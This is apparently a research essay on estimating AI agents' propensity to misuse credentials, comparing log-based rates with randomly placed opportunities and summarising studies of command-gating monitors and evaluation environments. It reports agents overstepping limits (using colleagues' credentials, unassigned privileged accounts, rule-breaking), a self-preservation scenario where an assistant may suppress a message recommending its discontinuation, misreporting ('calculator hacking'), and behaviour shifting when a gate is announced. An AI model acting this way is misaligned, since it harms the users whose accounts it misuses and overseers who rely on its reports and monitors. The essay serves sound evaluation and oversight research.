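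In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao and colleagues reran 99 logged episodes (their term for sessions) with the same inputs and random seeds. The same model reproduced all of them, and a new model reproduced none. The original model reproduced only two when just the low-level software changed, and one when just the numerical precision changed. These software and precision changes prevent exact replay of most episodes, but they don't bias a weighted estimate if the model's probabilities of acting stay the same. A new model usually changes those probabilities.

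A log can be incomplete if it omits the developer's standing instructions, or if it stores the whole transcript when the model received a shortened summary. Either gap could leave a confounder unrecorded. For example, an instruction to finish the task no matter what could make an agent both search more files and use what it finds.

Files that the agent hasn't read can't affect its next action, but acting on an opportunity may take several commands, and those can depend on the state of the machine. Zhao and colleagues had one agent begin a task and a second agent continue in the same workspace without seeing the first agent's conversation. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of these relays, compared with 17.8% of runs that began in a clean workspace. An analyst who saw only the second agent's instructions would have missed a difference in the workspace that clearly affected its conduct.

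Model version can also be a confounder. A provider may update the model behind an unchanged name. If the new version both explores more and uses more credentials, pooling the two versions creates an association between O and Y(1) that adjusting for the recorded history does not remove. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) discusses a related problem in training, where the ratio used to reweight data loses its clear meaning if nobody has kept the model version that generated them.

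Adjustment also requires that the logged opportunities all be of the same kind. Richardson and colleagues list, among the assumptions behind potential outcomes, that a treatment has no hidden versions. A token in a file called "shared" and one in a colleague's private notes are different kinds of opportunity. If ordinary sessions mostly contain the first kind and widened sessions the second, weighting mixes them in proportions that the evaluator didn't choose.

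### Long histories rarely repeat

A more complete record makes positivity harder to satisfy. Full transcripts almost never repeat, so an analyst will seldom find the same history both with and without an opportunity. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe this as a general tension in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Each extra variable makes hidden confounding less likely but the treatment easier to predict.

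Common estimation methods need a strict form of positivity, in which every unit's chance of treatment lies between some fixed η and 1 − η. If η is 5%, nobody can predict treatment from the recorded variables with more than 95% accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues prove that as the number of variables grows, each one must on average add almost nothing to the prediction. (The random-placement rate needs only the lower limit, since histories that always contain an opportunity have a weight of 1.)

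Agents' histories are unlikely to meet this requirement. A command that opens a configuration file is good evidence that a credential is about to appear. If the only token on the machine is in one file, the agent sees it if and only if it opens that file. The log then contains no opportunities for histories in which the agent left the file closed, and the agent may be most careful in those histories. The history used in this calculation has to end before the credential appears, because text that already contains the credential predicts the opportunity perfectly.

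One option is to adjust for a summary of the history. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in a summary is enough if the summary contains everything in the history that helps predict the treatment. In the 1,000 sessions, the summary was only whether the agent had widened its access. A deployer might be able to justify such a summary if, for example, administrators leave tokens in about 2% of repositories and nothing about the tasks predicts which ones. But if messy repositories contain more tokens and also cause more errors, leaving messiness out of the summary makes it a hidden confounder.

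Analysts can also drop histories that never contain an opportunity. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that this changes the quantity being estimated, because the result describes only the remaining cases. In the example without ordinary opportunities, analysts would estimate an uptake of 20% for 100 sessions and have no estimate for the other 900. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) takes a third approach, training a simulator on logged sessions and then running a different agent inside it. A simulator can generate histories that the log lacks, but analysts can't use the log to confirm that those histories are accurate.

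The remaining option is to collect the missing cases. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) combine existing logs with a limited number of targeted trials. They choose trials that reduce a mismatch score, which is the sum of (target share)² / (sampled share) over all situations. For the two kinds of session in the example, the score is 0.1² / 0.735 + 0.9² / 0.265 = 3.07. Dividing the 68 opportunities by this score again gives an effective sample size of 22. Another 100 opportunities, all in ordinary sessions, would lower the score to 1.19 and raise the effective sample size to about 142. Li and colleagues tested their method on two simulated control problems and on driving logs, but not on language-model agents.

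*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes a philosophical problem with units that have no chance of treatment, which is that it is unclear what their potential outcomes would mean. The problem is less serious for agents, because an evaluator can usually copy a session in which no credential appeared, add one where the agent can see it, and observe what happens.

### Replaying a log under a proposed change

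*AGENT-RISK* applies these ideas to deciding whether a deployer's existing logs are enough to approve a change to a running agent. It doesn't estimate propensity, but its results are relevant to estimating it because random placement would be one such change.

In the main experiments, a second model scores each command for risk before it runs, and a gate can act on the score. The logged gate lets every command through. A stopping gate would end the episode at the first command above a threshold, while a retry gate would refuse the command and let the agent try something else. Zhao and colleagues replay each logged episode up to the first step where the new gate would act differently from the logged gate.

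| Under the new gate, the episode would | Evidence about its harm |
|---|---|
| Run exactly as logged | The log |
| Stop early | The log up to the stop, plus a value the deployer declares for what follows |
| Continue differently | Similar logged cases, new runs or worst-case bounds |

The declared value for a stopped episode is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues assume that no harm follows a stop, and they don't test this in their runs.

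If a change to the system would make an episode continue differently, the log is sufficient only if it meets two conditions. First, anything the changed system would show to an unchanged component, such as the model, must have some chance of appearing under the current system (a form of positivity). Second, the log must include the inputs to those components, the inputs the change itself uses, and everything needed to calculate the harm. The g-formula then gives the changed system's harm, even if no logged episode would run exactly as before. This result is theoretical, and the experiments don't test it.

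A retry gate fails the positivity requirement because the logged gate never refuses anything, so the log has no examples of how the agent responds to a refusal. Placing a credential at a history where none ever appeared fails the requirement for the same reason. Finding out how the agent responds to the credential then requires running the agent with it in place. Without that run, researchers can only put bounds on the response.

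### Two gates that the log could not decide

Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes of an agent working at a command line in a sealed test environment. Harm meant breaking a stated rule, for example by using the network or deleting files outside the workspace. They would approve a retry gate only if they had 95% confidence that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. They then assessed two gates, the second much stricter than the first.

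| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a blocked command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, from the log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm, in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from reruns and from live runs | Reject | Approve |

The log alone could not settle either gate decision, because both ranges include 25%. The log is consistent with an agent that gives up after any refusal, which would produce the lower figure in each range, and with one that breaks a rule whenever it gets another step, which would produce the upper figure.

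The researchers had saved the machine's state before risky commands. To settle the question, they restored those states, refused the command and let the agent continue. For the second gate, the log alone was enough to identify 410 harmful episodes, and the reruns added 730, for a total of 1,140 out of 7,200. Counting each refusal as a stop would have avoided the reruns, but relying on that count would have meant approving the first gate and rejecting the second, the reverse of the correct decisions.

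Once the log existed, the reruns used 15% as many model calls as the live tests of both gates. They also used about half as many calls as the smallest live test that would have led to both decisions in 90% of random samples, a size the researchers calculated afterward. The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the live results, which makes the agreement more convincing.

Restoring a session partway through is difficult. In an earlier experiment, all ten attempts failed the researchers' checks. All 3,961 restored runs in the later experiment were valid, but the checks on the restored machines compared only their files. The evidence also comes from one family of fairly small open-weight models, which weren't trying to evade oversight. In a separate test, announcing a stopping gate in the agent's instructions raised the share of episodes the gate stopped by seven percentage points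 (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), so logs from an agent that doesn't know about a gate may not apply once it does.

The longer the episodes, the more outcomes have to be determined by rerunning them. In a log of 600 episodes, a retry gate would have left 77% unchanged at the first step and 57% after 40 steps. The log doesn't show how the other 43% would have ended with the gate in place, so from the log alone, the harm rate after 40 steps could be anywhere from 4.3% to 47.3%.

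### Recording when harm occurred

Evaluating a gate that stops episodes requires no reruns, but the log must record when harm happened. Suppose an episode has four steps, the gate would stop it at the third, and the log records only that the agent broke a rule at some point. The gate would have prevented the harm if the agent broke the rule at the fourth step, but would have been too late if it did so at the second.

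Zhao and colleagues used 300 episodes to measure the effect of this missing detail. With harm recorded at each step, they could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep harm to at most 6.4%. Without that record, they had to count every episode in which harm might have come before the stop, and the certified limit rose to 15.9%. In a second log of 1,000 episodes, it rose from 5.1% to 11.1%. More episodes would reduce the sampling error in these limits but wouldn't show whether the harm or the stop came first.

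Weighting an agent's opportunities depends on the order of events in the same way. If a log shows that an agent used a colleague's credential and chose an administrator's tool, but not which it did first, the analyst can't tell whether to give that opportunity a weight of 2 or 50.

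## Why random placement of opportunities identifies the agent's response

When an evaluator uses a random draw to decide which decision points contain an opportunity, the agent still shapes its own history but can't influence the draw. The points with a placed opportunity are therefore a random sample of all the points where the evaluator could have placed one, and the share of these opportunities the agent takes is an unbiased estimate of its random-placement rate. The evaluator can make this estimate without knowing why opportunities arise in ordinary use.

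### From a random draw to a rate

Let Z be the result of a random draw at a decision point. If Z = 1, the evaluator puts a colleague's credential in front of the agent, and if Z = 0, the evaluator adds nothing. A computer draws Z = 1 with a fixed probability, say 20%, and uses no information about the session.

Whenever Z = 1, the agent has an opportunity in view, so its observed action Y is Y(1), what it would do with an opportunity:

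E[Y | Z = 1] = E[Y(1) | Z = 1]

Y(1) depends on the agent, its history and the randomness in the model's output. The draw depends on none of these, so Z is independent of Y(1), and the average over the selected points equals the average over all of them:

E[Y(1) | Z = 1] = E[Y(1)]

The left side of the first equation is a share that the evaluator can count, and the right side of the second is the random-placement rate. In the covariance identity, Z takes the place of O, the covariance with Y(1) is zero, and the gap disappears. (In any one experiment, the draws may happen to fall more often where the agent is inclined to act. This error averages out to zero over repeated experiments and shrinks as the number of placements grows.)

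Weighting a log requires a similar independence, but the analyst has to assume that the log records every confounder. A random draw is unrelated to confounders whether or not anyone recorded them. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) gives the same reason for trials in which software repeatedly randomizes whether to send a person a message. The repeated draws balance unobserved variables between the moments with a message and those without. The draw also guarantees positivity wherever the evaluator makes it, including in kinds of session where a credential would never have appeared by itself.

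In the example of 1,000 sessions, suppose the evaluator places a credential in 200 of them at random.

| | Access widened | Access not widened | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Expected placements | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Uptake when there is an opportunity | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Expected risky actions | 4 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

Random placement gives an expected rate of 5.8 / 200 = 2.9%, compared with 15.0% in the logs. The evaluator doesn't have to know which sessions had widened access, or even that access matters.

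The estimate is still imprecise. If the agent took 6 of the 200 placed opportunities, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The interval excludes the rate observed in the logs, but reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would require about 1,100 placements.

Random placement also corrects the ranking of agents A and B, whose log rates put them in the wrong order. With 200 placements each, both agents would get about 100 in hard sessions and 100 in easy ones. On average, A would take 14 and B would take 10, the correct rates of 7% and 5%. Chance would still reverse the order about one time in five, but with 4,000 placements each, a reversal would be very unlikely.

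### What the evaluator has to know and record

The argument holds only if the evaluator knows the probability of each placement, marks the placed opportunities in the data, and makes sure the agent sees them.

The placement probability can vary between sessions. Suppose the evaluator places a credential in half of the widened sessions and a sixth of the ordinary ones. This gives 50 placements with 10 expected misuses in widened sessions, and 150 placements with 1.5 expected misuses in ordinary ones. The raw share is 11.5 / 200 = 5.8%, twice the correct rate. Weighting each placement by one over its probability gives (10 × 2 + 1.5 × 6) / 1,000 = 2.9%. The calculation is the same as for a log, except that the evaluator chose the probabilities and knows them exactly. Placing more credentials in widened sessions also makes the estimate more precise, because the agent's behaviour is less predictable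 there. If the evaluator calculates uptake separately for each kind of session and then combines the results, this allocation lowers the standard error from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.9.

Marking the placed credentials matters because the agent still comes across others in the usual way. In the 800 sessions without a placement, the agent would see about 54 credentials and misuse 8.1 of them. An analyst who pooled these with the placed ones would get 13.9 / 254.4 = 5.5%, which mixes the log rate with the random-placement rate.

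The estimate has to include all 200 randomly selected sessions, even those that would have contained a credential anyway. Removing those sessions would reintroduce selection bias, because the agent's earlier choices helped determine which sessions they are. About 10 of the 20 widened sessions would be removed, compared with 3.6 of the 180 ordinary ones, and the estimate would fall to 2.0%.

### Placed opportunities and found opportunities

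Now suppose the evaluator leaves the credential in a file, and the agent sees it only if it opens that file. The draw again selects 20 widened sessions and 180 ordinary ones. The agent finds the credential in all 20 widened sessions but in only 18 of the ordinary ones. When it finds the credential, it still misuses it 20% of the time in widened sessions and 1% of the time in ordinary ones, so the expected number of misuses is 4 + 0.18 = 4.18.

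| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per opportunity found | 4.18 / 38 | 11.0% |
| Per opportunity placed | 4.18 / 200 | 2.1% |
| Random-placement rate | 5.8 / 200 | 2.9% |

The rate per opportunity found is biased in the same way as a rate computed from logs. Widened sessions are 10% of the placements but 53% of the opportunities found, because which placements counted depended on the agent's searching. Random placement doesn't prevent this bias if the analyst discards the placements the agent missed.

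The rate per opportunity placed counts every session in the group to which it was randomly assigned. Medical statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis and use it when some patients don't take the drug the trial assigned them. The agent finds 19% of the placed credentials and misuses 11% of those, so its rate per opportunity placed is 19% × 11% = 2.1%. This is the right figure for a deployer who wants to predict misuse of credentials that administrators leave in files, as long as the evaluator put the test credentials in similar places.

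The two rates can move in opposite directions when an agent changes how it searches. Suppose an update makes the agent open every file, and so find all 200 credentials, but doesn't change how it responds to them. Its rate per opportunity found drops from 11.0% to 2.9%, which makes it look almost four times safer, but its expected misuses rise from 4.18 to 5.8.

An analyst could try to recover the random-placement rate by counting each of the 18 credentials found in ordinary sessions ten times, since the agent found a tenth of the credentials in those sessions. This gives (4 + 0.18 × 10) / 200 = 2.9%. The method works here only because the example assumes that, within each kind of session, finding a credential is unrelated to using it. Weighting a log requires the same kind of assumption. Without it, the agent's response to the 162 missed credentials is unknown, and the random-placement rate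 could be anything from 2.1% to 83.1%.

A better solution is to deliver the opportunity directly. Qian and colleagues distinguish "push" components of a health app, such as notifications, from "pull" components, such as a library of advice. A pull component helps only people who recognise that they need it and decide to look. A credential in an unopened file is like a pull component. To push it, the evaluator would insert it into the output of a command the agent has already chosen to run.

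Even then, the software around the model might cut off a long output before the credential reaches the model. The evaluator can check for this in the model's input. Excluding such cases is safe only if the agent's behaviour did not contribute to the cutoff, and it may have if the agent asked for an unusually long output.

The test by Lim and Neo falls between these designs. A language model chose where to cut each session, ranking the possible points and taking the one that best suited the scenario rather than picking at random. But the three tested models didn't influence that choice, because the sessions came from Claude Code and none of the three was a Claude model. All three continued the same 100 sessions. This rules out one source of selection in comparing them, because none could steer toward or away from opportunities before the cut.

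After the cut, the agent still had to find the colleague's credential, and in some runs it never did. The model writing the command results was instructed to observe the scenario rather than force it, and Lim and Neo accept fewer opportunities in exchange for realism. Their misuse rates, like the 2.1% in the example, therefore depend both on how often the agent found the credential and on how often it misused it once found. They had also excluded sessions with known misalignment, so their results provide little evidence about how the models would continue a history in which an agent had already misbehaved.

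### Trials that randomise within a person

Researchers who develop health apps have used this kind of design, called a micro-randomised trial, for about a decade. Software makes repeated random draws for the same person, often hundreds or thousands of times. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) describes BariFit, a trial for people who had undergone weight-loss surgery. Every morning for 112 days, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving a reminder to record what they ate. The outcome was whether they completed the food log that day, a yes-or-no result like an agent's uptake.

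Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, set out how to analyse such trials with potential outcomes. If A = 1 means that the app sends a message, and p(H) is the known probability of sending it after history H, the average effect of a message on what happens next is

E[A × Y / p(H) − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − p(H))]

The first term estimates the average outcome with a message, and the second estimates the average outcome without one. In the agent example, the two terms are 2.9% and 1.0%, so placing a credential raises misuse by 1.9 percentage points. The second term is above zero because the agent sometimes finds a credential that nobody placed. A health researcher usually wants the difference between the terms, while an evaluator who wants the random-placement rate needs only the first term.

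Boruvka and colleagues also show that estimates from randomized data can be biased if the analyst ignores the probabilities used to randomize. They simulated trials in which a person's circumstances affected both the chance of treatment and how well it worked. The true average effect was −0.20. When circumstances had the most influence, a standard regression gave an average estimate of −0.10, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 78% of the time. Their method, which weights by the known probabilities, gave an average estimate of −0.20, and its intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time.

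#### Moments when a draw is possible

Health trials don't randomize at every moment. HeartSteps, a trial of suggestions to move more, treated people as unavailable while they were already walking and while they were driving, because a notification could distract a driver. The estimated effect applies only to moments when people are available.

Earlier treatment can affect when a person is available, so the available moments are not a fixed population. Boruvka and colleagues note that someone who receives many messages may lose interest in the app and become available less often. They therefore define potential outcomes for availability as well as for the response. The comparison between messages and no messages is still fair because the software makes each random draw after the person has become available.

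The same is true of agents. An evaluator might be able to place a credential plausibly only when the agent runs a command whose output could contain one. Suppose the agent runs 40 such commands in each widened session and 10 in each ordinary session. If the evaluator makes a draw at every command, 4,000 of the 13,000 draws, or 31%, come from widened sessions, even though only 10% of sessions are widened. If uptake is the same at every command in a session, the estimate is 6.8%.

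This is the correct rate per command, and 2.9% is the correct rate per session. An evaluator who wants the rate per session could make one draw per session, for instance at the first suitable command. With random placement, the agent doesn't choose which eligible points contain an opportunity, but its behaviour can still affect how many eligible points each kind of session contributes.

Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, argue that the effect of a treatment at unavailable moments is of no scientific interest because, for example, nobody should send messages to someone who is driving. This reasoning only partly applies to agents. If an agent reports a rejected token and ends the session, there are no later moments at which to place an opportunity. The agent's caution reduces risk in deployment, but the estimate does not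 include this effect.

#### Repeated placements and several kinds of opportunity

Each effect in a micro-randomised trial is an average over the treatments people received earlier, so it depends partly on how often the trial treats them. Lin and Qian stress that the effect of one more message is different from the effect of sending a message every time. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may likewise respond differently to its tenth placed credential than to its first. Evaluators who place credentials in half of all sessions could therefore get a different risky-action rate than those who place them in 1%. Boruvka and colleagues recommend always reporting the distribution of treatments with the estimated effect, and evaluators can report their placement probabilities for the same reason.

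The draw can also choose among several options. Lin and Qian describe the MiWaves trial, in which an app for reducing cannabis use chose at random among six types of message and no message. An evaluator could choose among a token in a file marked "shared", a token in a colleague's private notes, and no token. The evaluator, unlike someone analyzing a log, then sets the mix of opportunities and can estimate uptake for each kind.

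These methods usually assume no interference between people. Boruvka and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail if an app has a social media component. A credential placed in a shared repository creates the same problem, since an agent in a session with Z = 0 might read it or read another agent's message about it. Running each session in its own copy of the files prevents this, but also removes any real effect that agents have on one another.

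### Experiments that always supply the opportunity

Some of the most careful work on propensity always gives the agent an opportunity and randomly varies the circumstances around it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind from AISI. In one of its 11 test environments, an assistant decides which workplace messages a chief executive most needs to see, and it has an opportunity to suppress a message that recommends discontinuing it. The other environments contain comparable opportunities for "unsanctioned behaviour", the study's term for actions that violate norms or people's intentions.

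The researchers varied 12 features of these environments. They called six strategic because they affect whether unsanctioned behaviour would serve an AI pursuing its own goals. Examples are a threat to replace the AI, human review of its actions, and a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. The six non-strategic features include the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or consult people.

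The researchers chose the value of each feature at random, independently of the others. Runs with a goal conflict therefore had, on average, the same mix of threats, dates and instructions as runs without one, so the researchers could attribute a difference in behaviour to the conflict. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model in which each feature multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour.

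Four features had the largest effects:

- giving the AI a stated goal
- a conflict between its goals and people's
- an explicit instruction to avoid actions people would disapprove of
- instructions about acting independently

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, puts the effect of each of the first two at roughly a factor of 1.5. In 92% of the cases where stated goals or goal conflicts clearly affected a model in a given environment, the effect was an increase. Whether the unsanctioned action would succeed made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, but caution that the environments often presented this feature subtly and the models may not have understood it as intended.

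For most models, strategic features accounted for 30% to 70% of the explained variation in behaviour. This share depends on which features the researchers included.

Randomly varying a feature can show that it changed behaviour, but not why. In one environment, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned behaviour is failing to send it. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, even though the decision was urgent. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have been a benign response to a tense situation.

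#### Guarding against circular analysis

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which the search for an effect makes the effect look real. Suppose researchers try many versions of a scenario in which an AI faces a threat of replacement, run each version ten times, and keep one in which the AI misbehaves twice. If the true rate is 2% in every version, the two cases were due to chance. When the researchers remove the threat and run the scenario again, the observed rate will probably fall from 20% to about 2%, even if the threat had no effect.

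To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They looked for revisions that raised unsanctioned behaviour on average, rather than only under a particular threat or for a particular model. They believe this protects their comparison of the features but say it doesn't show that the results apply to more natural settings.

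Random placement also doesn't make the absolute rates informative about ordinary use, which is one reason the study emphasises relative effects. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise a rate of 2.9% to 4.3%, or a rate of 15.0% to 20.9%. To work out the absolute increase, a deployer would need to know the starting rate in ordinary use, and can't get it from environments designed to provoke misbehaviour.

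As in *PropensityBench*, every run contains an opportunity, so the agent can't select its own opportunities. But the researchers also wrote the histories that come before them. The study randomises features of the opportunities it supplies, whereas estimating a deployer's random-placement rate would require randomising whether an opportunity appears in the deployer's own sessions.

#### When the authorised route fails

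*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) also supplies the opportunity every time, but uses a fixed grid of conditions instead of random draws. The benchmark has seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline, and the shortcut is to use a higher-privilege account that it wasn't assigned. Each task has eight variants, most of which differ from a baseline in one respect, such as monitoring or the stakes.

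Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Raising the stakes had no comparable effect. Blocking the procedure resembles a server rejecting the coding agent's token, so the result suggests that agents may take shortcuts much more often after this kind of failure.

The overall rate of 5.1% gives each variant equal weight because each had 210 runs. The 15.7-point increase in the blocked variant amounts to 33 additional cases, so that variant supplied at least 33 of the 86 cases. In two other variants, the rules permitted the shortcut. A deployer whose official procedures rarely fail would need to weight the variants differently, even if its agents responded as they did in the benchmark. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, so the overall rate describes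 most of the models poorly.

### The missing comparison

Searches of research preprints found no study that measures both a log rate and a random-placement rate for the same agent, so the size of the selection error in real deployments is unknown. The 12.1-point gap in the 1,000-session example illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of the gap a deployer would find.

The closest work is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They took conversations with an existing model, removed everything after a randomly selected user message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour to predict how common it would be after the new model's release.

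Two comparisons separated two sources of error for GPT-5.4. The first tested the simulated environment by comparing GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour when responding to conversations from its own deployment with its actual rates. The second tested the effect of history by comparing GPT-5.4's responses to its own conversations with its responses to conversations from GPT-5.2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error across 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

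That factor indicates how much it mattered that another model had shaped the earlier conversation. It may be larger for coding agents, because their dozens of tool calls give them more ways to affect what they see later. The two models were also closely related, and the data excluded traffic from Codex. Both rates being compared count misbehaviour per response, so they are closer to incident rates, and neither is a log rate or a random-placement rate.

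Random placement is hard to do in practice because an evaluator can't safely let an agent misuse real accounts. Williams and colleagues addressed this obstacle in a separate experiment, using about 120,000 internal coding sessions and having a second model simulate the results of the agent's commands. Another model was then asked to pick the real continuation over the simulated one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had aids such as the original session and a copy of the code from that time, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. An evaluator could use a similar simulator to insert a fake credential at a randomly chosen step, although the experiment didn't test this.

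An evaluator could compare the two rates directly using the example's 1,000 sessions, estimating the random-placement rate from the 200 with a placement and the log rate from the other 800, which run as usual. A typical result would be 6 misuses in 200 placements and 8 in 54 opportunities that arose on their own. The 95% confidence intervals, about 1.4% to 6.4% and 8% to 27%, don't overlap, so 1,000 sessions could be enough to detect a gap this large. Smaller gaps would take many more. If the log rate were 6% and the random-placement rate 3%, an evaluator would need about 10,000 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, mainly because so few opportunities arise in ordinary sessions.

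## What random placement does not measure

A random draw stops an agent from influencing which of its sessions contain a placed opportunity, but the rate at which it takes those opportunities still depends partly on what it did earlier in the session. The rate also leaves out opportunities the agent would have created for itself, and acting on those can cause a large part of the harm it does.

### The agent's own histories

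The agent from the 1,000-session example (agent C) widens its access in 10% of sessions. It uses 20% of the credentials placed in those sessions and 1% of those placed in ordinary sessions. Another agent, D, uses credentials at the same rates as C in each kind of session but widens its access in 30% of sessions.

C: 10% × 20% + 90% × 1% = 2.9%

D: 30% × 20% + 70% × 1% = 6.7%

D's rate is more than twice C's, even though the two agents are equally likely to use a credential after the same kind of history. The rates differ because D uses an administrator's tool more often. A developer who thought the rates measured only how the agents respond to credentials would mistakenly try to change how D handles them.

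Both rates are correct. If stray credentials began turning up at random in D's sessions, D would use 6.7% of them. The effect of a message in a micro-randomised trial likewise depends on the trial's policy. Lin and Qian consider this useful, because researchers can then use the effect to judge whether sending the message more or less often than the trial did would help. A random-placement rate is similarly informative about small changes to the deployment where an evaluator measured it. But health researchers choose their trial's policy and can publish it, whereas an agent's own actions produce much of its history, and a model update can change that history without anyone deciding to change it.

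### Putting two agents in the same situation

To compare only how two agents respond to an opportunity, an evaluator can place it before either agent has acted, start both agents from the same saved histories, or report uptake separately for each kind of history.

| Method | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement in the agent's own sessions | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Placement at the first step | 1% | 1% |
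| Shared histories, 10% with widened access | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Shared histories, 30% with widened access | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Separate rates, widened / ordinary | 20% / 1% | 20% / 1% |

The second row assumes that both agents treat the start of a session like an ordinary session. Placing opportunities at the first step is easiest, and it makes the comparison fair if both agents have the same tasks. But it misses the situations that matter most here, since nearly all of C's misuse in the log follows widened access. No command has failed by the first step either, and Yang and colleagues found that failures made models much more likely to choose broad tools.

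Evaluators can keep those later situations by using shared histories, which are sessions saved up to some step for each agent to continue. If the agents respond differently, the choice of histories can decide which one looks safer. For example, suppose D instead used 10% of credentials in widened sessions and 4% in ordinary ones. If 10% of the histories had widened access, C would score 2.9% and D 4.6%, so C would look safer. If 30% did, C would score 6.7% and D 5.8%, so D would look safer. An evaluator who takes all the histories from one agent therefore favors one of the agents, perhaps without noticing.

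OpenAI's deployment simulation uses shared histories by having a new model write the next response in an older model's conversations. Its forecasts were worse when those conversations were older or less similar. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour then differed by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The better-behaved of two models could be identified from the WildChat estimates 63.9% of the time, which is above chance but too unreliable for close comparisons. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results, all from successive GPT-5 models, don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

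Coding agents add a practical difficulty, because a saved transcript does not include the machine's state. *MiRL* (2026), which trains agents to correct specific misbehaviours by restarting them just after the misbehaviour, describes one way to recover that state. It reruns the recorded commands in a fresh environment and keeps the history only if every command returns exactly the same output. This check is sensible for training, but discarding histories could reintroduce selection into an estimate of propensity. If 80% of C's ordinary histories reproduced and only 40% of its widened ones did, perhaps because broad tools interact with more outside systems, 720 ordinary and 40 widened histories would remain. C's estimated rate would fall from 2.9% to (7.2 + 8) / 760 = 2.0%.

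An agent may also notice that it didn't write the history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked about trivial preferences, such as independent games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rephrasings. They then inserted an argument for the other answer into the model's record, as if the model had written it. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on where they were placed, and it never misidentified text that the researchers had left unchanged.

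A model could change its behaviour without recognising the insertion. When the insertion was a whole earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the inserted turn as its own. Across models, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (0.08). Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Matching the style of shared histories to each agent would therefore probably make the insertion harder to detect without stopping the agent from drifting back to its own habits.

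It is unclear how much this matters for coding sessions. In one set of coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work, so its denials weren't good evidence that it could recognize text it hadn't written. In another test, Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue a conversation, and the models almost never remarked on replaced turns. In either case, a shared history may match one agent's own writing more closely than another's, since one of the agents being compared may have written it or may write much like its author.

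Calculating a separate rate for each kind of history avoids borrowed transcripts and shows directly that C and D respond alike, but it needs more data. With 200 random placements, C would have about 20 in widened sessions, and if it misused 4 of those, the 95% confidence interval would run from 8% to 42%. The comparison can also suffer from collider bias again, this time from selecting on widened access instead of the opportunity, and more data won't fix that. D widens its access in 300 sessions and C in 100, so D's widened sessions probably include many that C would have handled with ordinary tools. If those tasks are easier, D's uptake in widened sessions may look low for reasons unrelated to its readiness.

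### Credentials the agent went looking for

All three methods give the agent the opportunity, but an agent that has created its own opportunity may already have a plan for using it.

Suppose that in 10 of every 100 sessions, an agent decides to get into a colleague's account, searches until it finds a token, and uses the token in 8 of the 10. In the other 90 it never searches, but would use a token in 9 of them if one appeared in each. If an evaluator places a token in every session before any search begins, and the agent uses placed tokens as readily as those it would have found, the evaluator should see misuse in 8 + 9 = 17% of sessions. The agent's uptake of self-created opportunities is 80%. Neither rate can be inferred from the other. A second agent might also use 17% of placed tokens but never search for one, in which case its uptake of self-created opportunities would be undefined.

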